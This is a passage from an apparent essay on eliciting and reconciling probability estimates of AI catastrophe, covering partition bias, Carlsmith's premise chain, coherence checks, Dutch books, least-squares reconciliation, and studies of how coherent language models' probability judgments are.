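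Such corrections can go badly wrong for small probabilities. If w is 0.4 and someone answers 15%, the weighted-average correction gives −8%. An answer of 5% becomes negative whenever w is above 0.1. The power rule never gives impossible numbers, but its results can be very different from those of the weighted average. With λ at 0.5, the power rule turns a reported 5% into 0.3%, while the weighted average with w at 0.05 turns it into 2.6%. For an estimate of AI risk, the choice of correction could matter more than the bias. Using a weight from another study won't solve this, since the implied weights in Ding and Feldman's replication ranged from 4% to 47%.

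### When nobody has the full list

These methods assume that somebody can list the possible outcomes. *How many alternatives?* (2009) argues that in many practical predictions the list is incomplete or open to dispute, and surveys ways of coping. One is to let a person's preferences determine the partition. A government deciding whether to pay for emergency shutdown equipment might need only three classes: AI catastrophes the equipment would stop, AI catastrophes it wouldn't, and no AI catastrophe. The decision justifies those classes, but giving each an equal share of the probability can still distort the estimates. Another government with different options would use different classes, and might assign a different probability to the same catastrophe.

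Smithson discusses Reverse Bayes, a rule the economists Karni and Vierø proposed for keeping the ratios between the old possibilities the same when a new one turns up. If two strains of a virus account for 40% and 60% of cases, and a third strain then takes half of all cases, the first two should fall to 20% and 30%. As a counterexample, Smithson gives a case where the old ratio should change because catching the new strain protects people against the second strain more than against the first.

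The rule is still a useful check when the list changes but the facts don't. The hospital doctors' answers break it, because they made gastroenteritis about 1.6 times as probable as ectopic pregnancy on the short list but made the two nearly equally probable on the long one, and nothing about the patient could justify that change.

People can also give a lower and an upper probability. *Human Judgment under Sample Space Ignorance*, by Smithson, Bartos and Takemura, reports five studies that compare such judgments with rules for incomplete lists of outcomes, mainly those of the statistician Peter Walley. In Walley's best-known rule, the range doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the outcomes. If an event has happened k times in N cases, the range runs from k/(N + s) to (k + s)/(N + s), where s is a fixed number that sets the amount of caution. One occurrence in eight cases, with s at 2,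 gives 10% to 30%. With no cases at all, the range is 0% to 100%, which reflects the lack of evidence about an unprecedented event but doesn't help in judging it. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that ordinary people's ranges do depend on how the outcomes are divided.

Smithson thinks there are few effective strategies. He repeats advice from his work with Ben-Haim to expect more surprises than feels natural, keep options open, and prefer courses of action that people can still adjust and whose consequences they can see. This advice is more about making decisions than assigning probabilities.

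### Giving different people different wordings

The researcher writes differently worded versions of the question in advance, gives each participant one at random, and publishes the results for every version. This measures how much the wording matters and prevents the researcher's choice of wording from determining the result unnoticed. It doesn't make any one person's answer less biased.

AI Impacts assigns wordings this way in its surveys of AI researchers, and has kept the questions nearly the same from survey to survey so that readers can compare results across years. Assigning wordings this way means that far fewer people answer each question. AI Impacts reports similar medians for its four questions about extinction or a comparable outcome, but this is evidence only about those wordings, none of which listed premises or ways to avoid a catastrophe.

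Asking some people about the opposite outcome is a weaker check than it seems. The probabilities people give for an outcome and its opposite can add up to 100% within each wording, even when they differ between wordings, as they did in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. A useful set of questions also has to vary the number of classes or the amount of detail.

### Carlsmith's restated argument

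Carlsmith tried several versions on himself. He reduced his six premises to three, and he also rewrote both lists so that each item is a reason the catastrophe won't happen. The shorter rewritten list has three items: APS systems don't become feasible (35%); if they do, safe ones turn out not to be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (65%); and if safe ones are much harder to build, the dangerous ones still don't disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (80%). The chance of avoiding the catastrophe is therefore 35% + 65% × 65% + 65% × 35% × 80%, or about 95%.

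Every number in the reversed lists is 100% minus its original, so the totals had to agree. The comparison between six premises and three is more informative. In the shorter version, Carlsmith lowered his probability for the premise about safe systems from 40% to 35% because the question no longer assumed strong incentives to build APS systems. Without those incentives, a dangerous system is less likely to look worth deploying. He put the probability of strong incentives at 80%, so the 35% is consistent with his other numbers if he would give the premise 15% when incentives are weak (80% × 40% + 20% × 15% = 35%).

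His final 20% fits less well. Of the 35 points, 32 come from cases with strong incentives, where his last three original premises multiply to 24.7%, so the final figure should be at least 32/35 of 24.7%, or 22.6%. This gap explains why his shorter argument came out slightly less probable than his longer one.

Carlsmith found the cross-checking somewhat helpful but doubted that it removed much bias. He also thought it might be worth expanding the argument into many more premises, to expose conditions hidden inside the original six, though he didn't attempt it. Other people could answer his versions without knowing his numbers, but the reversed versions would need rewriting first, because many readers would lose track when judging whether something won't happen, given that several other things haven't failed to happen, as the later items require.

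### One chain asked in four ways

The following example uses invented numbers throughout. Suppose 800 people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2060, defined as people permanently losing control of their future to AI systems. The chain has four premises, each assuming the earlier ones:

1. Companies build AI systems that plan better than people.
2. Companies put these systems in charge of important infrastructure.
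3. Some of the systems try to take power that nobody meant them to have.
4. People fail to stop them and permanently lose control.

One group of 200 randomly chosen people judges how likely each premise is to be true, with two examples of how it could come true. A second group of 200 judges how likely each premise is to fail, with two examples of how that could happen, such as a treaty or a technical obstacle. A third group judges two broader premises, one combining the first and second premises and the other combining the third and fourth. The last group answers one direct question. The first three groups also estimate the chance of a catastrophe that bypasses the chain, because the direct question covers that possibility too.

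The table shows the answers of the person with the median total in each group, so that the numbers in a row multiply correctly. In each of the first three groups, that person gives 1% to other routes.

| Version | Invented answers | Product | Total with other routes | Middle half of the group's totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to catastrophe | 70%, 60%, 40%, 30% | 5.0% | 6% | 2% to 15% |
| Exits to safety | 40%, 45%, 65%, 75% | 2.9% | 4% | 1% to 11% |
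| Two coarser premises | 50%, 20% | 10% | 11% | 4% to 24% |
| Direct question | 12% | none | 12% | 3% to 25% |

The second row lists chances of failure, so the product is 60% × 55% × 35% × 25%. Each of these four numbers is within 10 points of its counterpart in the first row, but together the differences cut the product by over 40%.

A fair one-line summary would be "Median estimates ranged from 4% to 12% across four wordings, with 200 people answering each." The full table should accompany it, because answers vary more among people given the same wording than between wordings, and readers need to see both. The 4% to 12% range isn't a confidence interval. The wordings could share a bias, in which case the best estimate might lie outside that range.

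Averaging the four totals would give about 8%, but that figure depends on which versions the researcher included, and adding a second direct question would raise it. Checking whether a decision would change within the range is more useful. All four medians support a policy that makes sense at any risk above 1%, but only two support one that needs a risk of 10%.

In the table, the first group's probabilities for the first two premises multiply to 42%, compared with 50% in the coarser version, and those for the last two multiply to 12%, compared with 20%. The proportional gap is larger for the last two, so follow-up interviews to find the cause should start with how people imagine a system trying to take power and whether they think anyone could stop it.

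### No neutral level of detail

One objection to using equal detail is that someone has to decide what counts as equal. Doctors have an accepted list of illnesses, but there is no such list of ways the next fifty years could go. "Governments regulate AI" might count as one way to avoid a catastrophe, or as twenty, one for each government. Giving two examples on each side doesn't guarantee balance, because one pair may be more vivid or more probable than the other.

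Redelmeier and colleagues compare unpacking to measuring a coastline, whose length grows as the map becomes more detailed. Measuring two coasts on the same map is fairer than using a detailed map for one and a rough map for the other. But the comparison supports the objection, because even the relative lengths of the coasts depend on the map. Extra detail adds more length to a rugged coast than to a smooth one. Likewise, unpacking both sides in more detail will favour the side with more possibilities that people had overlooked.

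The objection shows that no single version is correct, but a person whose answers differ between versions is still making a mistake, because a coherent person gives an event the same probability however the future is divided. The level of detail also needn't be one author's choice. Someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who doesn't could write versions of equal length, and each could check that the other's version describes the same event. If people's answers still depend on which version they read, the result should include the size of that difference.

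## Checking probabilities for consistency and reconciling them

A coherence check tests whether the probabilities a person has given for related events together obey the rules of probability. It can reveal some mistakes before the outcomes are known, and it is one of the few tests available for estimates of AI catastrophe. Anyone who finds an inconsistency then has to decide how to turn the conflicting numbers into a consistent set.

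The traditional argument for coherence is that someone with incoherent probabilities would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, called a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of someone who assigns 60% and 50% to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. This person would pay $1.10 for two tickets that are certain to return $1 between them, just as the options trader would pay $120 for bets certain to return $100. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

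The same thing can happen with a chain of premises. Suppose someone gives premise A 60% and gives premise B 50% if A is true, which implies 30% for both. Asked directly about both, they say 20%. A bettor can exploit the gap with three bets:

- buy from them, for $20, a ticket that pays $100 if both premises are true
- sell them, for $50, a ticket that pays $100 if B is true, with a refund if A is false
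- sell them, for $30, a ticket that pays $50 if A is true

The bettor starts with $60. If premises A and B are both true, the bettor receives $100 and pays out $150. If either is false, the bettor pays out $50. The bettor makes a $10 profit in both cases.

This person has given the same outcome two different probabilities, so a decision that depends on it could change with whichever number they happen to use. This is a bigger concern than losing money, since people can refuse such bets.

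Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that a forecaster who is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

### Checks for a chain of premises

The probabilities in a premise chain can't contradict one another, because each is conditional on a different set of earlier premises. Any six numbers between 0% and 100% would therefore pass a coherence check, including Carlsmith's. To check a chain, one has to ask for at least one more probability that the others already determine.

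| Check | Extra question | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | How likely is this premise to be false, given the earlier ones? | The two answers sum to 100% |
| Product and direct estimate | How likely is the conclusion? | The answer equals the product plus the chance of other routes |
| Alternative ordering | How likely is B, and how likely is A if B is true? | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B) |
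| Two cases | How likely is B overall, and how likely is it if A is false? | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) |

The complement check is the easiest to run and probably the least informative, since people's answers to two complementary questions usually sum to about 100% even when their other answers are badly inconsistent. Comparing the product of the step probabilities with a direct estimate of the conclusion's probability is a stricter test, but the two must cover the same event and deadline.

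People think about the premises differently when they assess them in a different order. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to strong incentives for building advanced AI, and a 10% chance to catastrophe if those incentives exist. That implies an 8% chance of both. Starting with catastrophe instead, they give it a 12% chance, and say that if it happened, there would be a 95% chance that strong incentives had existed. That implies an 11.4% chance of both. Perhaps they pictured a different route to catastrophe when they started with it.

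The ordering check is useless when the conclusion implies the premise. AI systems can't disempower humanity unless somebody can build them, so the probability that they can be built, given that they disempower humanity, is 100%. Multiplying in the reverse order therefore gives the same number as estimating the probability of disempowerment directly.

None of these checks works well if people calculate the last answer from the earlier ones. A researcher learns more by asking the questions on different days, or by mixing them with unrelated ones.

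### Treating each number as a measurement

*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) compares a person's incoherent probabilities to a surveyor's measurements. Measured angles and distances never fit together exactly, so the surveyor adjusts all of them until they satisfy the laws of geometry. The paper likewise treats stated probabilities as noisy measurements of the person's underlying coherent probabilities.

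They also describe an alternative in which an outsider uses the stated numbers as evidence about the world, which can lead to very different answers. If a weather forecaster says 60% before every rainy day and 40% before every dry one, a listener who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing 60%. But the outsider needs to know how the forecaster's numbers relate to what happens, and nobody has a record of this for AI catastrophe.

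The surveyor's approach requires only a judgment of how reliable each number is. The standard method, least squares, makes the numbers coherent while keeping the total of the squared adjustments as small as possible. Each squared adjustment is first divided by the number's error variance (its typical error, squared), so changing an unreliable number adds less to the total than changing a reliable one by the same amount.

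In one example, a man assigned probabilities to five exhaustive causes of his eventual death, and they totalled 83%. If all five are equally reliable, each rises by a fifth of the missing 17 points, or 3.4 points. The man also gave a range around each probability, and Lindley and colleagues used these ranges to adjust the less certain probabilities more.

For a chain it is again easier to work in logarithms. Take the person who gave A 60%, B given A 50%, and both 20%. The product, 30%, is 1.5 times the direct estimate, and the adjustments have to close that gap. Each number's share is:

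share of the adjustment = (its error variance) / (sum of the three error variances)

With equal variances, each share is a third, so the adjustment factor is the cube root of 1.5, or about 1.145. Dividing both premises' probabilities by this factor and multiplying the direct estimate by it gives about 52%, 44% and 23%. These are consistent, since 52% of 44% is about 23%.

If one of three numbers has twice the typical error of the other two, its variance is four times theirs, so it gets four sixths of the adjustment and the others get one sixth each.

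| Assumption about reliability | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| All three have equal errors | 52% | 44% | 23% |
| The direct estimate has twice the error | 56% | 47% | 26% |
| P(B given A) has twice the error | 56% | 38% | 21% |
| P(A) is known exactly | 60% | 41% | 24% |

Assumptions about the size of the errors matter more in a long chain. Suppose six premises multiply to 5% and the same person's direct estimate is 12%. If all seven numbers have equal errors, the reconciled answer is 10.6%, much closer to the direct estimate, because the product combines the errors of six numbers. If the direct estimate's typical error is about 2.4 times that of a premise, the two methods get equal weight and the answer is 7.7%. Carlsmith's worry that a direct forecast hides how many things must go wrong is in effect an argument for assuming that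 the forecast has a large error, but nobody knows how large.

Adjusting the logarithms of probabilities can also push an estimate near 100% above it. With premises of 99% and 90% and a direct estimate of 95%, dividing the discrepancy equally among the three logarithms would raise the 99% to 101%. Log odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) avoid impossible answers, but finding the solution requires a computer.

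Asking extra questions can make the reconciled probability more precise as well as consistent. Lindley and colleagues consider a team whose match begins with a coin toss. Someone estimates the team's chance of winning the match overall, then its chances if it wins the toss and if it loses the toss. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, combining them cuts the error variance to a third. They warn that the gain is much smaller when the errors go in the same direction, which they expect in most applications.

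### Errors that survive reconciliation

Least squares assumes that each number is as likely to be too high as too low. When a bias makes them all too high or all too low, the adjustments can go in the wrong direction.

Reconciling probabilities can make one of them less accurate, as in the previous section's invented example about a share index. Someone gave 26% to one range, 32% to another and 38% to the two combined, although the evidence supported 10%, 20% and 30%. Adjusting all three equally so that they add up lowers each part by 6.7 points and raises the whole by 6.7 points, to about 45%. The answer for the whole was 8 points too high and is now about 15 points too high.

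Probabilities can be consistent, leaving nothing to adjust, and still be too high. Suppose the evidence supports 40% for A and 30% for B given A, and therefore 12% for A and B together. A person who overestimates all three might say 60%, 50% and 30%. These are consistent, because 50% of 60% is 30%, but the last is two and a half times what the evidence supports.

Reconciliation can correct only errors that make the probabilities inconsistent. Someone who never thinks of a particular route to catastrophe will leave it out of the premises, the direct estimate and the estimate for "other routes", so reconciling the probabilities will not correct the omission.

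### Combining many judges

Averaging is the usual way to combine experts' probability estimates. As Predd and colleagues explain in *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* (2008), it works properly only if every expert is coherent and answers every question, but real experts are often incoherent and leave some questions unanswered.

Skipped questions can make the averaged probabilities incoherent even when each expert's own answers are coherent. Suppose one expert gives A 40% and gives A and B together 30%. Another skips the question about A and gives A and B together 70%. The averages are then 40% for A and 50% for A and B together, but A and B together can't be more probable than A alone.

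Osherson and Vardi proposed a remedy in 2006, the coherent approximation principle. It selects the coherent set of probabilities closest to all the experts' estimates. In this example, that set gives 47% to A and 47% to "A and B". *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating* describes the principle as a generalisation of ordinary averaging. If every expert is coherent and gives a probability for every statement, the result is the ordinary average.

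Another possibility is to give more weight to people whose probabilities are coherent. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski and three co-authors (2013) asked forecasters extra questions about related events, then used the answers to correct each person's probabilities and decide how much weight to give that person. In data from two studies, this improved accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average.

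The gain was larger for the British intelligence analysts who judged which of four tribes a detained man belonged to. When Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami made each analyst's probabilities coherent and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%.

That task suited the method unusually well because the analysts' four probabilities had to total 100%, which exposed their shared upward bias. The probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises have no required total, so a similar bias could go unnoticed.

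### Whether coherence predicts accuracy

Perfectly accurate probabilities are always coherent, though coherent ones can be inaccurate. Mathematicians have proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever happens. Suppose someone gives an event 60% and its negation 50%, then lowers each by 5 points. The quadratic penalty for the two answers falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if the event happens and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't, so the improvement is guaranteed but tiny.

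It also applies only to the total error. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the right answers were 40% and 30%, that correction would reduce the total error but make the first probability less accurate.

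Early studies often found no connection between the coherence of people's probability judgments and their accuracy. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the Relationship Between Coherence and Accuracy in Probability Judgments*, ran a larger experiment with poker novices, occasional players and experts. The more coherent groups were more accurate, as were the more coherent individuals. The researchers explain this with a sampling model in which people who call more cases to mind become both more coherent and more accurate.

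Poker players get feedback from thousands of hands. On a question without such feedback, people could get a high coherence score just by knowing the rules of probability. For example, someone who answers 50% for each of six premises and 1.6% for all six being true would get a perfect score.

### Language models as a test bed

Language models are convenient subjects for this research because a researcher can ask one the same question in many separate sessions without its earlier answers affecting later ones.

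In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events, such as icy and snowy weather in England. They combined each model's answers into sums that should equal zero if the probabilities are consistent, as Costello and Watts had done with people. The sums for all four models deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's, although those for the larger models deviated less.

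Those models are now several generations old. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a 2026 comparison in which GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people.

Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave 40% and 38.3% to two ranges of a share's return and 81.7% to the two combined. A bettor could guarantee a profit of 1.1 cents by staking a third of a dollar on each of the three answers.

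They showed 15 models the past 60 daily returns of an unnamed share and asked 14 questions about the next day, each in a new session. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But this may be because weak models are bad at both, so it doesn't show that any one model's coherent answers are its accurate ones.

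In further tests, adding a note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent. The most harmful of the irrelevant notes increased incoherence about tenfold. One of the worst was an admission that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. A news headline about the company also greatly increased incoherence, even though it contained real information.

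Asking all 14 questions in one session almost eliminated it. Filbry and colleagues found a similar difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and the older Qwen 2.5. They used 30 sets of questions about future events, ten for each of three rules. In separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations more than half the time. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma. These two models can evidently apply the rules when their earlier answers are in the same chat.

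*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether inconsistency signals error within a single model. The questions had exact answers and used the two-case check (the law of total probability). In one question, news sources disagreed about whether a textile plant would close. The correct chance of closure was 11.4% if a particular source was careful and 37.4% if it was careless, and the source had a 25.8% chance of being careful. The overall chance is therefore 25.8% × 11.4% + 74.2% × 37.4%, or 30.7%. The models gave all these numbers in separate sessions.

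| Model | Average gap between direct and calculated answers (log odds) | Share of cases where the calculated answer was closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 44% |

The two most coherent models had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Direct answers with large gaps had roughly two to five times the error of those with small gaps. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because when two answers are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. Still, the gap is a useful warning, and it can be calculated without knowing the right answer.

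A gap between the two answers doesn't show which one to believe. The calculated answer was closer to the truth in fewer than half of cases for every model. Among cases with large gaps, it was closer 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

The models are also biased in different directions. Some of the questions were about claims with several parts that all had to be true, much like a short premise chain. Haiku's direct answers to these tended to be higher than the calculated ones, as people's often are, and Gemini's tended to be lower. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several wordings should help. Gemini's mostly stayed the same across wordings, so asking repeatedly would not remove it.

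### Repairing a model's forecasts

Yuan and colleagues tried to use inconsistencies to improve forecasts of real events. They gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and a set of forecasting questions, then had it answer related questions about each event, such as whether the opposite would happen. They trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and produce new probabilities. The table shows the change in the Brier score, a quadratic penalty where lower is better.

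| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model, with the reasoning | −9.3% |
| Trained model, without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Smallest correction that makes the forecasts coherent | −2.8% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make the numbers consistent without seeing the reasoning | +4.0% |

The trained model also reduced the inconsistencies by 82% to 90%. But perfect consistency was neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy. When instructed to, GPT-5.1 made its probabilities fully consistent, but its forecasts got worse.

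Most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from reading more reasoning, and the related questions seem mainly to have improved consistency. When Yuan and colleagues instead trained a version on ten separate attempts at the same question, its score improved by 8.9%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 9.3% improvement with related questions.

In a simpler test, Jhang similarly found that rescaling a model's probabilities for three exhaustive options to total 100% brought no confirmed gain in accuracy.

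### Having a model score an argument's premises

If a model is asked in one chat for probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises and a direct estimate for the conclusion, the six probabilities may multiply exactly to the direct estimate. This match would be weak evidence of careful judgment, because the model can see its earlier answers and make the last one fit.

Asking each question in a separate session is a better test. The wording should be neutral, with no hint of what the asker believes. The questions should include how likely each premise is to be false and how likely the conclusion is to be true. Each should be asked in several wordings, to distinguish lasting disagreements between the answers from random ones.

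If the product comes out at 5% and the direct estimate at 12%, the experiments give no general reason to prefer either, and averaging them would hide the disagreement. A more promising approach is to show a model all the answers with the reasoning behind each and ask why they differ. When Yuan and colleagues gave an untrained GPT-5.1 the reasoning as well as the numbers, its Brier score improved by 5.8%, although its forecasts remained almost as inconsistent as before. In a premise chain, the reasoning might show that the direct estimate included a way for the conclusion to be true that the premises leave out, or that the model estimated a premise without assuming an earlier one.

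These results may not carry over to very small probabilities. Potash used only questions whose correct answers lay between 10% and 90%, where an inconsistency of 2 points is minor. If the correct answer is 1%, an overestimate of 2 points gives 3%, which is three times too high.

Asking several models helps only if their errors differ. They were probably all trained on much of the same writing about AI risk, so their probabilities could agree, pass every coherence check and still reflect the mistakes in that writing.
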